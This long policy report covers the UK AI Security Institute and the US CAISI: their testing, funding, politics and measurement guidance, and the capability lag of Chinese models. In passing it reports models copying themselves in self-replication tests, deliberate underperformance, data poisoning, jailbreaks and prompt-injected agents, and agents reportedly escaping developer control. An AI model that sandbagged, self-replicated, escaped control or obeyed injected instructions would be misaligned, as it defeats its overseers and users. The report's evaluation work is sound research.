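The institute also tested whether this knowledge helps people who lack it. It asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the equivalent figure for the group with a model would be about 54%. Writing a feasible protocol does not show that a non-expert could carry it out, although the institute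 has confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols work.

Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of a model released six months earlier, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. But the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and some developers' safeguards were much weaker than others'.

On loss of control, models' success rate in simplified tests of self-replication, where a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes underperform on purpose when a tester told them to. The institute had no evidence that models had attempted either spontaneously.

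These are among the most useful public figures on the subject, because one team ran the same tests on many companies' models over two years. Other researchers cannot fully check them, because the institute combines its results, does not compare named developers, and keeps its most dangerous tasks secret. A success in these tests is stronger evidence than a failure, since better tools or a larger computing budget often improves a score, and the institute warns that it may underestimate the most that models can do.

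### Its standing among state institutes

UK AISI's claim to lead the world's state institutes is strongest on resources and published evaluations. Stan reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its research goes beyond testing individual models. In 2025 it published a study in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants on how AI persuades people. It also worked with Anthropic that year on what Beaumont called the largest study yet of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

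Other governments have copied the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. This is good evidence that governments find the institute useful, though they might copy its structure without relying on its research.

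Leading this group is also a modest achievement, because several of the other institutes do little research of their own. Companies and independent evaluators are stronger competitors, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the institute facing growing competition from American nonprofits and other public bodies. The institute produced some of its best-known results, including the data-poisoning study, with companies, which deserve part of the credit.

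The institute competes with those companies for staff but pays far less. Its pay ceiling of £145,000 is high for the British civil service, but many of its employees turned down packages worth millions of pounds or dollars at AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well regardless. Some employees describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay long, so the institute could quickly lose the unusual expertise it depends on.

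Recruiting from the industry also raises a question about the institute's independence. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and was its chair in May 2026, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but a less obvious one remains for any employee who hopes to work for a company whose models the institute tests. Nobody has shown that this has affected a result.

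### Access by consent and plans for legislation

The institute's most serious weakness is that others decide which models it can test. In April it was the only non-American government body with access to Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it and released the model only to a set of US organisations. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American reviews come first. The aim was to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

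That is a defensible reason, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous in anyone's hands, and the Americans wanted time to repair their own networks. But it left Britain without the same chance to prepare. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again within about a month of the White House reversing its request in October. The quick recovery suggests that the companies still wanted to cooperate, but it does not protect the institute against another such request.

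One response is to make the institute less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers by setting requirements that the national accreditation service could use to certify firms. They also want it to lead research on verification and on ways to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They argue that a body from outside the two AI superpowers could be an honest broker on such questions. The institute could keep both roles if it lost access, but ministers would need to widen its remit for the first, and neither would replace pre-deployment testing.

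The other response is to give the state legal powers, and by October 2026 both ideas were part of a wider argument about the institute's future. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose, and described it as keeping Britain up to date with American and Chinese developments while having to act carefully as calls for regulation grew. Companies may be less open with testers whose findings could lead to a penalty, but they can refuse testers who have no legal powers.

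Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the government later spoke of a frontier AI bill to do this. The plans that Burnham set out on 30 November 2026 did not include one. The Prime Minister's Office instead promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its summary of the bill does not mention the power to inspect AI companies that ministers had reportedly added in October. That power is the closest thing to the statutory access the institute lacks, and it is unclear whether it will become law.

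Burnham's speech gave the institute more influence over policy. He was responding partly to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he read from when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The institute's directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

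One of the four principles Burnham announced is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the prime minister's suggestion that these experts could work inside the AI companies. That would give them a much better view of training and internal use than the institute has now. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly and that some wanted governments to intervene, but he did not say what would happen if a company refused.

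## The US institute from 2023 to 2026

The American institute began with much the same task as the British one. Like the British one, it has never had the power to compel companies to do anything. Two administrations have given it three names and different priorities. The most important change in its work came in June 2026, between the two renamings, when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

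### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside NIST, which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was set up to advance the science of AI safety, address the risks of advanced AI, and develop tests and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation".

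On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. They would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

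In November and December 2024, the US and UK institutes published results from joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute also issued a second draft of guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models.

### CAISI and its narrower mandate

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This description was odd because the institute had issued only voluntary guidelines.

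The new mandate made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing AI models. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for national security dangers, examine foreign models for flaws and hidden behaviour, and help NIST with voluntary standards. It was also to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives this mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI".

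The mandate directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not mention loss of control, one of the British institute's four original subjects. The list is not exhaustive, so CAISI could still study loss of control, and it had people qualified to do so. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The mandate also limits the centre's own national-security tests to "unclassified evaluations", leaving classified ones to other agencies.

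Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI continued testing models after its name changed and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, although observers had expected a turn from safety to acceleration. The centre's programme in late 2025, which NIST published, combined national-security tests with research on measurement, foreign political bias in models, and how much AI raises people's productivity.

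### New agreements and departing directors

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Axios reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell described a change of plan about who would direct the centre, and corrected an earlier statement that Burns would leave it altogether. The accounts agree that Burns lost the top job within days but differ on whether Burns also left the staff.

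The next director, Chris Fall, took over shortly before the centre's largest expansion of access to models. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test their models before and after release. It also said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. CAISI then had agreements with five leading American developers, up from two under Biden. An inter-agency group that CAISI oversees, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), was to assess the models.

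Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes parallel partnerships with the American and British institutes, which include both research on testing methods and tests of Microsoft's models. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which made the American side harder to follow. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

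Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Without a permanent leader, a technical team can keep working, but it is less able to defend its budget or its right to publish.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Its third section created a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how capable AI models are in cybersecurity. According to a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released on 26 June, the order put the process under the treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),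 which helps to protect civilian networks.

These agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access 30 days before the planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The agencies test the model, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessment with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department also takes part, so the order did not necessarily exclude CAISI, but it gave other agencies the leading role.

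Developers take part voluntarily. In May the White House had reportedly considered requiring them to get clearance for new models, but the final order was milder. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". He also criticised the lack of clear guidance on what to do when a test finds a threat.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a White House fight over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models, so its research continued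 after the instruction to pause publication.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in the letter of 26 June, addressed to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. He supported the effort to protect critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". The administration could have granted this modest request without revealing anything classified.

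### What the institute has published since June 2026

The institute did not fall silent. NIST lists three assessments of models and two guidance documents from the period after the reported instruction.

| Publication | Date in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | After 16 June | Chinese open-weight model |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | 23 July | Chinese model, with open-weight release planned |
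| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After 14 August | Chinese open-weight model |
| Key practices for incident readiness and response | Autumn | Incidents during training and evaluation |
| Draft SP 2400-801 | 24 November | Measuring uplift |

None of the three assessments is about an American model, but some information about American models has come out because the testers needed to compare the Chinese models with something. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the American models that are best at hacking completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated company network that UK AISI built. In a test of software exploits, the best models also ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious result, in about 20 of 41 tasks.

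Those are public findings about American models from after June, but they are of limited use. The text does not name the models behind the averages, so readers cannot tell which company's model is more dangerous. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the report covers how well Kimi K3's safeguards work but not how well its American competitors' safeguards do.

The companies' need for confidentiality is a possible innocent explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. CAISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, but it gets access to unreleased American models under agreements that may require confidentiality. UK AISI also relies on the companies' consent, yet it published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra.

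The halt also removed less from the public record than the news reports suggest. Every full assessment of a single model that NIST lists from the CAISI period covers a Chinese model, and the last full reports on American models are from the joint tests of 2024. CAISI's access to American models was growing when the administration stopped it from reporting on them, but it had hardly reported on them before.

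### The third name, the budget and a bill

NIST's centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as part of a government-wide change in terminology, and its mandate stayed the same. Trump, who had long disliked the word "artificial", announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the government would say "Super Intelligence" instead. A week later, an executive order required federal agencies to use the new term, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*.

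Other changes that autumn could affect the institute's work more. The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation could take over some of NIST and CAISI's current work on voluntary standards.

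Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither effect is visible yet, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

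The centre needs money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times as much. The ratios differ because only Transformer's includes the loan, and both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

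A House bill would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

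Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, which would raise the centre's funding slightly above the British level. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety testing.

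More money for the centre would not require anyone to act on its findings. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license independent auditors and require frontier companies to employ one, though the companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

### Guidance on measurement

The centre's least disputed contribution is its work on how to test AI models properly. Most of this work appears in the NIST AI 800 series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft of AI 800-2, which covers tests that a computer can run and mark without human help. AI 800-4 summarises workshops and published research on monitoring AI systems after their release.

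AI 800-3 addresses the common statistical mistake of confusing benchmark accuracy with generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers the same 70 of 100 questions correctly every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. But if the 100 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, its generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 61% and 79%. Another model's score of 74% on the same test would be weak evidence that it would do better on new questions.

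The document recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate this uncertainty more precisely. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and difficulty varies randomly across questions. Fitting this to the results gives estimates of both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Executive Gov, a trade publication, notes that the advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly, and that many evaluators still use simpler methods.

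The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), is about uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027. UK AISI measured uplift in a dangerous task by studying non-experts who wrote virus-recovery protocols, and CAISI planned in its 2025 programme to measure it in ordinary work. In both cases the result depends on the participants' prior skill, the time they have and the tools the comparison group may use. Two laboratories can therefore get very different figures for the same model, and an agreed method would make the figures easier to compare.

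The centre has also worked on obstacles to testing outside the laboratory. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. NIST hopes OpenMined's software will allow rigorous tests while protecting the secrets of developers and data owners. A separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, supports evaluation at the point of purchase. That could matter more than another guideline, because developers can ignore voluntary advice more easily than a large customer's requirements.

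Guidance on AI incidents began as a task in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the plan's instruction to include AI failures in existing emergency plans. The guidance that followed in autumn 2026 covers incidents during training and evaluation. It was timely because AI agents had by then escaped their developers' control in several reported cases.

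### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on 28 October 2026, resulted from a February 2025 research agreement with the institute. The government chose the subject. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse. DualChem instead uses 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

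Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The margin of error on the top score would be about four percentage points if the questions were a random sample, but experts selected them, so the score is a weaker guide to performance on chemistry questions in general. High accuracy is also an ambiguous measure of safety, because it makes a model more useful both to honest chemists and to people who want to poison someone.

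The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible dual use. Answering is often right, since much legitimate chemistry has a dual use. But Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and it told FedScoop that it found no such pattern. This suggests developers need to improve both how models recognise risks and how they act on them.

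Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results, and Scale earns money by building tests for governments and companies. DualChem is the closest thing to a public American government finding on a broad range of frontier models since June, although a company ran the tests and announced the results.

### Has the work stopped or become secret?

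Some evidence suggests that the US has given up public leadership in safety testing. The institute no longer reports on American models. In November the administration refused to give key documents about its unpublished testing framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

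Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported problems privately. But the companies were willing to credit a government tester, so the lack of credit for CAISI also suggests that it contributed less.

The other interpretation is that the US moved the work to agencies that are better at it. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a small team at NIST, and it can compare a model's methods with secret knowledge of real weaknesses. A detailed public account of how a model breaks into networks could also help attackers. In September, the White House asked for American reviews to come before British ones, which suggests that the government wanted to use its early access. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are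 taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process could influence how companies develop AI, even though much of the process is confidential.

This is a reasonable defence of secret cyber tests, but it does not cover everything that changed. The classified process measures cyber capabilities. Biological and chemical risks remain in CAISI's mandate, but the order provides no comparable new process for them. An institute can also publish its conclusions while keeping the details of its tests secret. UK AISI keeps its most dangerous tasks confidential but still published its Zero Energy results.

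Expertise has also had limited influence on American decisions. By July 2026 the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

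The US government may well know more about the hacking abilities of American models than it did in 2024. But leadership in safety research depends on findings that others can use, and only people chosen by the NSA's director can see a classified assessment. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, observes that other governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments or on the companies' own claims. These governments now have to turn to the British institute for public findings about the strongest American models.

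## Tests of Chinese models and the gap in capability

At the end of 2026, American companies build the strongest AI models. Chinese companies build the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. CAISI and UK AISI have tried to measure this gap. Their results are good evidence of who leads in capability, but it is debatable whether measuring a rival country's progress is safety research.

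### Who builds the strongest models

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts "notable" models by country. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or being cited by many researchers. For 2025, the index counted 50 from the US, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK. OpenAI released the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and China's Alibaba with 11.

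This count shows how much high-level work goes on in each country, but not who has the best model. Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the US, and that Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data end in December 2025, but *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, still cites a US lead of roughly seven months in 2026.

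Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both came out in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 18 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3.1, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative because OpenAI does not publish one.

Britain's position depends on how one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The AI Index lists one notable UK model for 2025, while Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both the US and the UK. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's capabilities index in late 2025, slightly above the 152 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Britain can therefore fairly claim to host some of the world's leading capability research, but it controls no frontier developer, because Google owns DeepMind.

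The two leading open-weight models are Chinese. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is practically level with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap between open and closed models is therefore similar, but not identical, to the gap between China and the US, because Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only as an online service and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss.

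### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking, the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

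The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In a simulated environment, these agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

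CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
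|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
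| Estimated overall ability | All nine benchmarks | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro was level with the American models in mathematics and far behind in hacking, rewriting software and abstract reasoning. The mathematics results are a poor measure of the gap because all the models scored close to the maximum. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so developers are less likely to have trained their models on the answers. V4 Pro's poor results on both suggest that its scores on public tests overstate its ability.

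### How to calculate a lag in months

CAISI estimates each model's ability with item response theory, a method from psychological testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty matches its ability. The same simple formula underlies the mixed models in the centre's AI 800-3 guidance. CAISI fitted it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and gave each of the five fields equal weight.

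Every additional 400 points on the ability scale multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

The lag in months is the time between American models reaching a level of ability and Chinese models matching it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, so the lag was about eight months. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's successive record-holding models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

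The margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, makes little difference to this result. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in a little over eight months, or about 55 points a month. At that rate, 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since a comparison using only the mathematics tests would have found almost no lag.

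A lag in time can also differ from a gap in scores. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been behind closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. But it also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The likely explanation is that progress comes in jumps. Suppose closed models reach 150 points in February and jump to 158 in April. An open model that reaches 150 in June is 8 points behind, but only four months late.

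Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models in the AI Index. A small percentage gap can represent months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points are only about 5% of a leading model's score, but they cover all the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI about eight months.

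### The shorter lag in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Its method is simpler than CAISI's. UK AISI finds an earlier closed model with results similar to the open-weight model's and counts the months between the two releases.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which test single skills such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks are suited to a novice with some technical background, and the hardest usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

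Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. UK AISI concluded that recent open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It had internally measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

One result does not fit this range. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must have been longer than seven months.

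CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6. It does not give either lag in months, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in hacking.

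| Chinese model | Tester | Kind of test | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
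| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

General and hacking scores give different lags because they come from different tasks, and a developer can catch up in one field faster than in others. CAISI fits a separate statistical model to the hacking benchmarks, so a weakness in rewriting software, for example, affects only the general score. Lags also differ within hacking, since a single step that a model cannot manage may stop a long attack. UK AISI has fewer simulated networks, such as The Last Ones, than short tasks, so it treats the networks as weaker evidence.

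The drop in the general lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that China is catching up. CAISI's July assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas in the spring and a fifth of its overall score. Removing it probably made the later lag look shorter.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. American models had improved sharply in April, after the release of the model that GLM-5.2 matched.

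UK AISI measures the lag mainly to learn how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can run a similar model in private with its safeguards removed. If open models reached the level of Mythos Preview after the same 4 to 7 months, they would have done so between August and November 2026. The institute warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in April.

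The lag also doesn't account for price. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with the stronger model. Repeated runs help only on tasks that a model can sometimes complete, but on those tasks V4 Pro may be more dangerous than its lag suggests.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test on 23 July, while Moonshot still controlled access. The test covered The Last Ones and ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

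NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Unlike those models, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

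The institutes said Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best recent models but did not state the lag in months. UK AISI's method would put it at about five months, because Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network. That estimate is rough because it depends on ten runs of one simulated attack.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It did so because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Both models have the same base model, and all the improvement came from further training. A developer can therefore shorten its lag in hacking ability within two months without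 building a new base model.

Besides the CAISI assessment that NIST lists, GLM-5.3 has been tested by organisations other than the US and UK institutes. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment on 30 October, which also found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

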